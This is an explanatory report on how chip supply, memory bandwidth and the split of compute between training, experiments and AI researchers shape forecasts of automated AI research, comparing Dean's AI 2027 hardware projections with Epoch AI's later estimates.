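# Modelling how compute and memory bandwidth set the pace of automated AI research

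## What these models calculate and from which inputs

Companies that develop AI systems now use those systems in their own research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists writing code, analysing papers and generating training data among the uses. Since 2023 a small group of economists and forecasters has built mathematical models to estimate how fast AI systems can improve AI with a given number of chips. The result is usually a research speed-up (how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it) or a date by which AI systems will do nearly all of the research. Several of the models also test whether progress would keep speeding up even if the developer never bought another chip or hired another person, which many authors call a software intelligence explosion.

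The models start from hardware because AI researchers are programs that need chips, both to run and to carry out their experiments. To run twice as many researchers, a developer needs twice as many chips or software that needs half as many per researcher. Outsiders can also roughly estimate the amount of hardware from factory output and large buyers' spending, but they have no similar data for good ideas.

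### What a chip does and how a language model loads it

An AI chip does many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Its processing rate is the number of operations it completes in a second. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It cost roughly $30,000, according to *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research organisation Epoch AI.

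Modellers use the H100 chip as their unit of compute. A chip that calculates 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the compute stock of a developer, or of the whole world, is the sum over its chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates that the world's stock was about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025.

Memory capacity and memory bandwidth also matter. Capacity is how many bytes fit into the fast memory next to the processors, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can move between that memory and the processors. Dean gives these figures for three Nvidia chips. The bandwidth in the H100 row is halfway between the bandwidths of two versions of the chip.

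| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 90 GB | 3.6 TB/s |
| H200 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |

The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, although its memory is larger and a third faster. According to Dean's figures, the WSE-3 from Cerebras, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, has the bandwidth of 5,800 H100s but about half the memory capacity of one. No single number for "compute" describes all of these chips well, and the property that matters depends on the work.

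Language models process text in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. When a model writes, it calculates one token from all the text so far, appends it and repeats. For each token, the chip must load from memory the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier text. An H100 chip can perform about 280 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, and a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so a chip writing a single text does about one operation per byte and leaves over 99 per cent of its processing capacity idle. Writing many texts together uses more of that capacity, because the chip loads the weights once per step for all of them, but everyday use still depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

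In training, by contrast, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight it loads for all of them. The processing rate is therefore usually the limit. Experiments are largely trial training runs, most of them far smaller than the run that produces a finished model, and they use a chip in much the same way. Reinforcement learning has blurred the line between training and generating text. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is much of the work, and its weights are then adjusted to favour the successful ones.

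### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

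Suppose a developer trains a model to a certain test score with 1,000 chips running for 100 days. Two years later, improved methods reach the same score in 100 days with 250 chips, so algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. If the developer has also expanded from 1,000 chips to 3,000, its physical compute has tripled and its effective compute has grown twelvefold, to the equivalent of 12,000 chips running the old methods.

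Real changes have been larger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Software gains also have an advantage over hardware gains, which *GATE* builds into its equations, because a better algorithm gets more out of every chip the developer already owns, while a better chip design helps only with the next purchase.

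The definition requires a fixed level of performance, but some of the most useful advances did not reach an existing level with less compute. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI adapted an existing model to hold a conversation. Nobody has a good way to express that step as a multiple of compute. The definition also concerns training, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run. Eth and Davidson had one estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months and another that the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 4 months, though falling chip prices and profit margins contributed to the latter. They used the midpoint, 6 months, for both, which is a reasonable working assumption but still a guess, and it is central to the calculation.

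### Six links from chips to faster research

The models use different equations and vary in how much they leave out, but most cover part of the same chain. Dean's projections for the first quarter of 2027 provide numbers for that chain.

1. *Hardware stock.* The modeller forecasts how many H100-equivalents a developer will have. Dean gives the leading company 7 million.
2. *Division among uses.* The developer splits them. Dean assigns 30 per cent to training runs, 27 per cent to generating synthetic training data, 14 per cent to experiments, 6 per cent to running AI researchers, 20 per cent to customers and the rest to monitoring.
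3. *AI researchers.* The 6 per cent comes to about 400,000 H100-equivalents by processing rate and, because Dean expects specialised chips, 800,000 by bandwidth. They run 300,000 parallel copies of a model, each at a serial speed of 230 tokens a second.
4. *Research effort.* A formula combines these copies with the human researchers and the experiment compute into one quantity of research.
5. *Algorithmic efficiency.* Research effort raises it, and each further gain tends to cost more effort than the last. For this quarter the AI 2027 scenario has progress running at four times its unassisted pace.
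6. *More capable and cheaper AI researchers.* With better algorithms, the same chips train a stronger model or run more copies of it. The calculation then returns to the third link.

By the fourth quarter, Dean's 6 per cent is enough to run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The company has more chips by then, and the model has shrunk from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming more capable.

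Dean calls the hardware forecast "uncertain but informed" and the division among uses a best guess, so the 6 per cent that determines the number of AI researchers comes from one of the weaker steps. The last link also combines two kinds of improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency, which is research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A model that adds up all research labour in a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and criticises earlier work, including Eth and Davidson's, on these grounds. The criticism applies only partly to Eth and Davidson, because they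 start from systems that can already perform every research task, but this leaves open how AI reaches that point.

### From the brain's computing power to models of research

Forecasters based AI predictions on hardware long before language models existed. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the operations per second of computers with those he attributed to the human brain. In 1988 he forecast human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons around 2000 and forecast it for the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, usually shortened to Bio Anchors, instead estimated how much compute it would take to *train* a system as capable as a human brain. The report also projected how far better algorithms would lower this requirement and how fast training runs would grow, and it forecast that the system would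 arrive once training runs were large enough to meet the requirement.

In Bio Anchors, algorithms and hardware improved at steady rates no matter who did the research. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, made both depend on research spending and let AI systems do a growing part of the work. Davidson names these as the two major changes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. His best guess is that AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that could perform a fifth of them. As training runs move through this range, AI automates more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up progress through the rest of the range. With the same assumptions about training requirements as Bio Anchors, the framework's median forecast was ten years earlier than that of Bio Anchors, though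 Davidson also allowed for larger spending on the final training run.

Epoch AI's *GATE*, from 2025, models the whole economy. In it, investment buys chips and research, the resulting effective compute automates jobs, and the extra output pays for more investment. The supplements to AI 2027, from April 2025, focus on the AI developer. They cover hardware, the arrival of superhuman coding, and the path from there to superintelligence. For that path, the forecasters estimated how long humans alone would need to reach the next milestone and then adjusted for the speed-up from AI.

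The research group Forethought published a series of papers that hold hardware fixed to see whether software progress could sustain itself. Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software improvement with the growth in research effort behind it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated how fast and how far software would improve, using four main inputs: the initial speed-up, the returns to software research, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve.

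The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the timelines and takeoff calculations of AI 2027, whose authors had come to think them too optimistic about early speed-ups. It models the automation of coding and then of research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It estimates how much effective compute automated coding requires by extrapolating the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts 33 parameters in the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight, which Kwa wrote in about 15 hours. His model omits research taste as a separate skill, and its automation level never reaches 100 per cent.

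The economists' models from 2026 focus more on the conditions for acceleration than on when it would happen. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and co-authors, adds a feedback loop in which higher output funds further research. Cunningham and colleagues model the whole system as a network of inputs and outputs, and use the strength of its connections to test whether acceleration would sustain itself. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper gives a two-part test, with one part for efficiency and one for capability.

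### Three uses of hardware under one word

Compute has three uses in these models. Training compute produces the AI models that a developer means to use or release, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs the trained AI models, here mainly as AI researchers. A chip can serve any of these uses, but only one at a time. *GATE* emphasises that a developer trains an AI model once and can then copy it freely, but needs chips for every hour that an AI researcher works.

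Inference compute can partly replace training compute. A smaller model that runs longer on a problem can match a larger one, and in GATE's worked example a hundredfold increase in inference compute has the same effect on capability as a tenfold larger training run. This substitution works only up to a few factors of ten, beyond which further gains require a larger training run.

Papers often use "compute" to mean only one of training, experiment or inference compute, and a reader has to check the equations to see which. In Tadepalli's model it means the fixed stock of chips that runs AI researchers, so, as Tadepalli acknowledges, the model cannot show whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would stop an acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a different constraint, in which the supply of research labour grows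 but the compute it works with stays fixed. GATE divides chips between training and inference and represents research as money, so it does not represent experiment compute separately.

Kwa's model uses a single compute variable, C, in three ways. C multiplied by software efficiency gives the effective compute of the best AI, which determines the share of research tasks that AI can perform. C is also the compute that research uses alongside labour in the formula for research output. Finally, C determines how much AI labour is available, but METR's note omits this quantity on the assumption that the remaining human work is always the slower part. Using one variable makes the model easy to follow, but the model's results would not change if a developer moved half its chips from serving customers to running experiments.

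Cunningham and colleagues treat training, experiment and inference compute as separate variables. Training compute raises the capability of the models, while experiment and inference compute both contribute to the search for better algorithms. This requires more parameters, few of which anyone outside the companies can measure, but it allows for shortages with different remedies. A developer short of inference compute has too few AI researchers, while one short of experiment compute has plenty of them but must wait for experimental results. Dean stops at 6 per cent because a larger share would provide more research labour but leave too little hardware to test the resulting ideas.

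## Forecasting how much hardware a developer will have

A developer's compute equals the world's stock of AI chips multiplied by the share that the developer uses. Dean forecasts the stock and the share separately. He also splits the growth of the stock into the performance of a given area of silicon and the area that factories produce:

*growth in the developer's compute = growth in performance per area × growth in area produced × growth in the developer's share*

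Dean forecasts that each year hardware performance will grow by a factor of 1.35, output by 1.65 and the leading company's share by about 1.5. Performance and output together make the world stock grow roughly 2.25 times a year. The rising share increases this to 3.4 times a year for the leading company, or about 40 times over three years.

### Chip performance and chip output

New chips are faster partly because they are bigger. Dean expects Nvidia's R200, a Rubin-generation chip that follows the H100 by about three years, to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100. The R200 uses about 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of area therefore rises by a factor of 2.5, or 1.35 per year, which matches a historical trend that Dean takes from Epoch AI.

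*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) splits the growth of the leading machines differently, into 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip each year. Larger chips raise performance per chip in this split, whereas in Dean's method they raise output. Either split works, but a modeller who multiplied the 1.6 for performance per chip by Dean's 1.65 for area would count the larger chips twice and get growth of 2.6 times a year.

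Dean's forecast for the world looks like this:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area produced (million H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Year's output (million H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (million H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110bn | $270bn | $400bn | $600bn | $1,000bn |
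| Power for AI data centres | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

In 2025, for example, 9 million H100-sized chips at 1.22 times the H100's performance per area make 11 million H100-equivalents.

### Why packaging and memory limit output before wafers

Making AI chips takes three kinds of production capacity, and the scarcest one limits how many chips can be finished. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts them into dies. Memory makers stack memory dies into HBM, and SK Hynix of South Korea has about 60 per cent of that market. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to the memory stacks closely enough to move terabytes a second between them.

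Wafers were plentiful because AI chips used only a small share of them. Dean estimates that AI chips took at most 3 per cent of the output of TSMC's two relevant processes in 2023, when some of those production lines ran at only 70 per cent of capacity. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 per cent of that capacity by 2027. Designers could therefore make more AI chips by taking wafers that would otherwise have gone into other products. But AI chips already took most of TSMC's packaging capacity, so designers had to wait for new packaging lines.

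Packaging and HBM capacity each grew by a factor of about 2.5 from 2023 to 2024. TSMC then planned to expand packaging by a factor of 1.6 each year, and SK Hynix projected the same growth in demand for HBM. Dean guesses that both companies will beat these figures and double their capacity each year, but he divides by 1.2 because taller memory stacks and denser packages are harder to make. The result is his annual growth factor of 1.65, which is close to what the companies had announced. Without the manufacturing penalty, the world stock would grow by a factor of 2.7 each year and reach almost 20 times its starting level in three years, compared with 11 times at Dean's rate.

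Dean was right about the bottleneck in 2025. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM limited production that year, but logic dies, the processors themselves, did not. AI chips used over 90 per cent of the HBM made in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and HBM prices rose sharply in early 2026 as demand exceeded supply. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, while Epoch AI puts logic dies at a steady 13 to 14 per cent. Other buyers use so little HBM that AI chip output now depends on how fast memory makers expand production, unless designers find ways to use less HBM per chip.

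Wafer supply becomes the limit once AI chips have used up the slack. TSMC's capacity on these processes grows by only about 15 per cent a year, far more slowly than packaging and HBM, so AI takes a growing share of it. Dean expects wafers to become the limit after 2027, slowing the annual growth of chip output from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25.

### From the world's chips to one developer's

The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips from cloud companies. Google and Meta own large fleets but devote much of them to recommendation systems and, in Google's case, to outside customers. Dean therefore makes two forecasts.

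Dean starts from capital spending to forecast how much hardware owners will have. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumes that 70 per cent of this, or $56 billion, would go on servers, up from 55 per cent the year before. That would buy 2.4 million H100-equivalents at $23,000 each. Prices differ between buyers. In 2024, Google paid about $22,000 per H100-equivalent because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, while the other large buyers paid between $36,000 and $39,000.

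The forecast for users depends more on judgement. Dean treats OpenAI as the leading company for illustration and forecasts that its share of the world's compute will rise from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027. Most of this gain comes from smaller users in the United States and elsewhere, whose combined share falls from 41 to 22 per cent. The leading company can outbid them only if its revenue grows fast enough, and Dean forecasts that it will reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026.

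Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Individual developers had much smaller shares. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative figures for the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, probably over a million for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. The five largest developers, which are these three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world total. The amount a developer uses can also change abruptly without any chips changing owner. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

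### The 2025 forecast against later counts

We can check Dean's April 2025 forecast against Epoch AI's estimates. For Google and Meta, the forecasts below add the purchases he expected in 2025 to his estimate of what each company already owned. For OpenAI, the forecast is the 9 per cent share of world compute that he gives the leading company between July 2025 and February 2026.

| End of 2025, million H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
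|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 | 20 delivered, 12 to 16 operating |
| Added during 2025 | 11 | about 13 |
| Owned by Google | 4.0 | 5 delivered, 4 operating |
| Owned by Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The two columns agree about as well as the data allow. For most of the estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of the 90 per cent interval is twice the lower bound. The database counts all chips delivered, including those not yet installed and those since retired. The operating figures in the table assume a lag of one or two quarters between sale and use. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations and Dean by operations multiplied by the number of bits, but the two methods give the same ratio for most chips.

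Dean's forecast of the world stock was close because two errors offset each other. By Epoch AI's count, Dean started too high and then expected too little growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, whereas Dean had 8.5 million. Most of that gap comes from chips from before 2024, for which Epoch AI's data are less complete.

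The growth rate matters more for the years ahead, and estimates of it depend heavily on the starting year. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Its latest estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times, because it covers only the period since 2024 and so leaves out 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that sales grew about sixfold. Dean's figures for yearly output grow 2.2 to 2.4 times a year over the same period. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, the delivered stock would pass 50 million by the end of the year, against Dean's 40 million. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July 2026.

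OpenAI's compute has grown faster than Dean's figure of 3.4 times a year. It roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it quadrupled again, it would reach 6.8 million at the end of 2026, close to the average of 7 million that Dean forecasts for the leading company in the following quarter.

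### What spending and power add to the forecast

Spending data give a second estimate of the growth rate, one that does not depend on factory capacity. The amount of new compute is spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies grows about 70 per cent a year and that chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of about 2.2 times a year, close to Dean's figure for output.

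Total AI capital spending is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, a level that Dean expected for 2027. Some of the extra money pays for more expensive memory, so a modeller should not convert all of it into extra chips. Scarcity also shows in the hourly rental price of AI chips, which rose about 30 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a more general shortage if present trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts.

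Electricity has so far constrained the forecasts less than memory has. Dean's forecast of 62 GW for 2027 includes 50 GW in the United States, about 3.5 per cent of the country's projected generating capacity, and he expects the leading company to have about 10 GW. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, three times its capacity a year earlier, and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter on American power supply that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

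Dean may still have underestimated the power needed per chip. His 15 GW for 18 million H100-equivalents is about 0.8 kW per chip, while OpenAI's 1.9 GW for 1.7 million is 1.1 kW. Data centres draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, so a forecast based only on chip specifications would underestimate the power even more. If a site's grid connection is fixed, needing a third more power per chip means it can run a quarter fewer chips.

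### Why memory bandwidth needs its own series

H100-equivalents measure processing power, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI published a separate count of bandwidth in March 2026. It multiplied quarterly shipments of each type of chip by that chip's bandwidth and got a total of about 70 million terabytes a second for all chips shipped since 2022, growing 4.1-fold a year. At Dean's figure of 3.6 TB/s per H100, that equals the bandwidth of about 19 million H100s.

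This total is probably for late 2025, so it can be compared with Dean's 18 million for the end of that year. The count uses Epoch AI's chip sales data, and the January 2026 edition ends in late October 2025 for Nvidia, early November for Google and December for some others. Multiplying the units in that edition by the chips' published bandwidths gives a little under 70 million TB/s.

Dean's 18 million refers to processing, so the count to compare it with is the one for processing, which is 20 million H100s. The count for bandwidth is almost the same, which means that the average chip shipped so far has had about the same ratio of bandwidth to processing as the H100, though individual chips differ widely. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China, has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing rate but slightly more bandwidth. Epoch AI's data contain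 about 1.5 million H20s, which together have the processing of only about 220,000 H100s but the bandwidth of 1.7 million. Nvidia's B200 has slightly less bandwidth relative to its processing than the H100. Dean expects the leading company to have its own inference chip in 2027 with the processing of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200.

A modeller therefore cannot forecast bandwidth by multiplying the processing forecast by today's ratio. The published growth rates don't show how the ratio is changing either, because the 4.1 is for a running total that starts in 2022, while the 3.3 from January is for quarterly sales. A running total that starts from nothing grows faster at first than the sales it adds up. A newer measure allows a fairer comparison because it covers processing, memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times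 in a year, while processing grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If this gap persists, forecasts that scale the number of AI researchers with H100-equivalents will be too low.

Counting HBM also misses chips that don't use it. Cerebras and Groq keep the model's weights in memory on the processor die, and Epoch AI's count leaves out both companies. A thousand Cerebras WSE-3 chips, which Dean prices at $2 million to $3 million each, would add 21 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, equal to 30 per cent of the total Epoch AI has counted. But together they would hold only 44 terabytes of data, about as much as 490 H100s. Adding their bandwidth to the total would greatly overstate how many copies of a large model the world can run, so these chips need a separate entry that also records memory capacity.

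### Slower growth towards 2030

One developer's compute cannot keep growing 3.4 or 4 times a year for long, because part of that growth comes from its rising share of the world's compute. If its share grew at Dean's rate of 1.5 times a year, a company with 20 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2027 would have all of it four years later. Epoch AI considers a milder case in which the two leading developers start with 20 per cent between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Once a developer's share stops rising, its compute grows only as fast as the world's.

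Growth in the world's computing capacity will probably slow too. Dean expects wafer supply to limit it, while Epoch AI points to money. Spending of $1 trillion a year is already almost 1 per cent of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies behind it. In September 2025, Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho also argued that compute scaling will slow as the lead times for new capacity lengthen.

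The table below extends Dean's 2027 figures to later years under three assumptions: a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, yearly output of 60 million and spending of $1 trillion. In this projection, each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as it did the year before, and no chips retire.

| World stock, million H100-equivalents | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Growth in 2030 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
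| The stock keeps growing 2.25 times a year | 225 | 510 | 1,140 | 2.25 times | about $5 trillion |
| Wafers limit chip output to 1.25 times a year | 200 | 370 | 660 | 1.8 times | about $2 trillion |
| Spending stays flat | 180 | 280 | 410 | 1.5 times | $1 trillion |

The spending in the first row would take about 5 per cent of today's world output, which is hard to imagine unless AI has already begun to speed up economic growth. Epoch AI makes the same point about a leading developer that tries to keep quadrupling its compute after its share has stopped rising, because total spending would then have to more than double every year. It does not expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029 if compute growth slows. Even flat spending, in the last row, quadruples the stock in three years, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in place and the new chips are better.

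Growth slows more sharply for a single developer than for the world. If the developer's share of world compute stays constant, its compute would grow by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.9 in 2029 on the two slower paths, after several years of growing by 3.4 or more a year. Models that assume a constant growth rate into the 2030s therefore overstate the hardware available in those years, and the error compounds.

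Slower growth also makes it less safe to ignore old chips. Chips more than five years old make up less than 2 per cent of the stock if it grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, but 13 per cent if it grows by a factor of 1.5. At the slower rate, a forecaster has to decide how many of the old chips still work and are worth the electricity.

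## Dividing the hardware between training, experiments and running AI researchers

The pace of research depends on how a developer divides its chips as well as on how many it has. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of its AI researcher on 6 per cent of its chips. It could run 5 million copies on the whole fleet, but it would then have no chips left to test their ideas. Outsiders know much less about the division than about the total, because developers rarely publish how they use their chips.

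### The division in AI 2027

Dean projects that training runs will fall from 40 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 20 per cent in late 2027, and customers' use from 33 to 13 per cent. Most of the freed share goes to experiments, which rise from 4 to 35 per cent. The share for running AI researchers rises only from 1 to 6 per cent.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | Growth in chips since 2024 |
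|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30 times |
| Synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 66 times |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% | 525 times |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 360 times |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% | 24 times |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 120 times |

The whole fleet grows 60-fold, from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents to 15 million, so even customers get many more chips. Most of the shift happens in 2027. By then the company is delaying the release of its best models because they are so useful for its own research. It has also stopped large runs of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Instead it keeps improving the large model it trained in 2026.

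Dean holds the share of compute that runs AI researchers at 6 per cent to leave enough for experiments, but he gives no calculation for this figure. He does make a rough check for 2024, when about 1,000 H100s would give each of 1,000 employees 800,000 tokens a day, or about 16 minutes of generation counting hidden reasoning. He finds this amount reasonable.

### What developers have spent

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI used its compute in 2024. According to press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, the company spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, which brings the total to $6.8 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes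 training from research.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development (R&D).

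Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated how many operations each released model took to train and converted these into chip-hours, assuming that ordinary training uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak rate. They priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. Because developers pay for a model months before its release, Denain and Wu compared each 12 months of spending with the models released in a period starting one quarter later.

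Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6 to 24. Three companies are a small sample, but the share was low at all of them even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

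These estimates do not fit Dean's 4 per cent for experiments in 2024. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's total compute spending, final training runs took 7 per cent and all other R&D took about two thirds. The other R&D includes experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and employees' own use of AI. If Dean is right that synthetic data took 20 per cent and running AI researchers took 1 per cent, about 45 per cent remains for experiments and unreleased models.

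Dean's description of the training runs implies a lower share for experiments, though still far above 4 per cent. He describes four months of pre-training on 100,000 H100s and another two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number. Together these would use 22 per cent of a 250,000-chip fleet's capacity for the year, compared with 40 per cent in his table. Counting all 22 per cent as training leaves about 30 per cent for experiments. A range of 30 to 45 per cent is therefore more plausible than 4 per cent, although it still relies on Dean's guess for synthetic data.

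The gap probably exists because Dean's training category includes trial runs, which models of automated research count as experiment compute. His 40 per cent is close to the 44 per cent that OpenAI's documents label as training, and only a sixth of OpenAI's training money goes to final runs.

Denain and Wu caution that shares of spending differ from shares of operations, because chips used for experiments sit idle more often, for example between runs or after a failed job. But Dean's table divides chips, not operations, and an idle chip reserved for experiments is still unavailable for anything else.

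If experiments already took 30 to 45 per cent of compute in 2024, Dean's 35 per cent in late 2027 is hardly a change. Experiment compute would grow roughly 50 to 70 times over the period, rather than 525 times, mostly because the fleet grows. The calculations behind AI 2027's dates treated labour as the only input to software progress, so the 4 per cent figure did not affect them. A model that includes experiment compute would forecast too much acceleration if it used Dean's shares.

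### Calculating the best split

A modeller can calculate the split between AI researchers and experiments instead of guessing it. Suppose that research output is

*output = Lᵃ × Eᵇ*

where L is research labour and E is experiment compute. The exponent *a* is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 per cent, and *b* is the same for experiment compute. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so that both inputs come from the same pool of chips. If a share *x* of the pool runs AI researchers and the rest runs experiments, output is proportional to

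*xᵃ × (1 − x)ᵇ*

This is highest when *x = a / (a + b)*, so the best split between AI researchers and experiments is *a* to *b*. At that point, moving a chip from one use to the other gains as much output as it loses. The best split does not depend on how many AI researchers a chip can run, because if better software doubles that number, output rises by a factor of 2ᵃ whatever the split.

This example uses the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Dean assigns to the two uses together in early 2027, with illustrative exponents of *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6.

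| Share running AI researchers | Chips for AI researchers | Chips for experiments | Research output (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140,000 | 1,260,000 | 83 |
| 33% | 467,000 | 933,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 700,000 | 700,000 | 95 |
| 80% | 1,120,000 | 280,000 | 63 |

Small errors in the split reduce research output only slightly, but large ones reduce it substantially. With these exponents, Dean's split of 30 to 70 in early 2027 loses less than 1 per cent of output, and an equal split loses 5 per cent. A developer that moved from the split in the last row of the table to the best one would gain as much research output as it would from buying two thirds more chips.

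The more work human researchers do, the smaller the share of chips that should go to AI researchers. Suppose that human and AI labour simply add up, and that AI researchers would need 300,000 H100-equivalents to do the human staff's work. The developer should then reduce the chips for AI researchers by *b / (a + b)* times that number, here 200,000, which leaves 267,000 for them. If replacing the staff would take 700,000 H100-equivalents or more, the developer should use the whole pool for experiments. This helps explain why a very small share for AI researchers made sense in 2024, when AI systems could do little research per chip, and why the share should rise as they improve.

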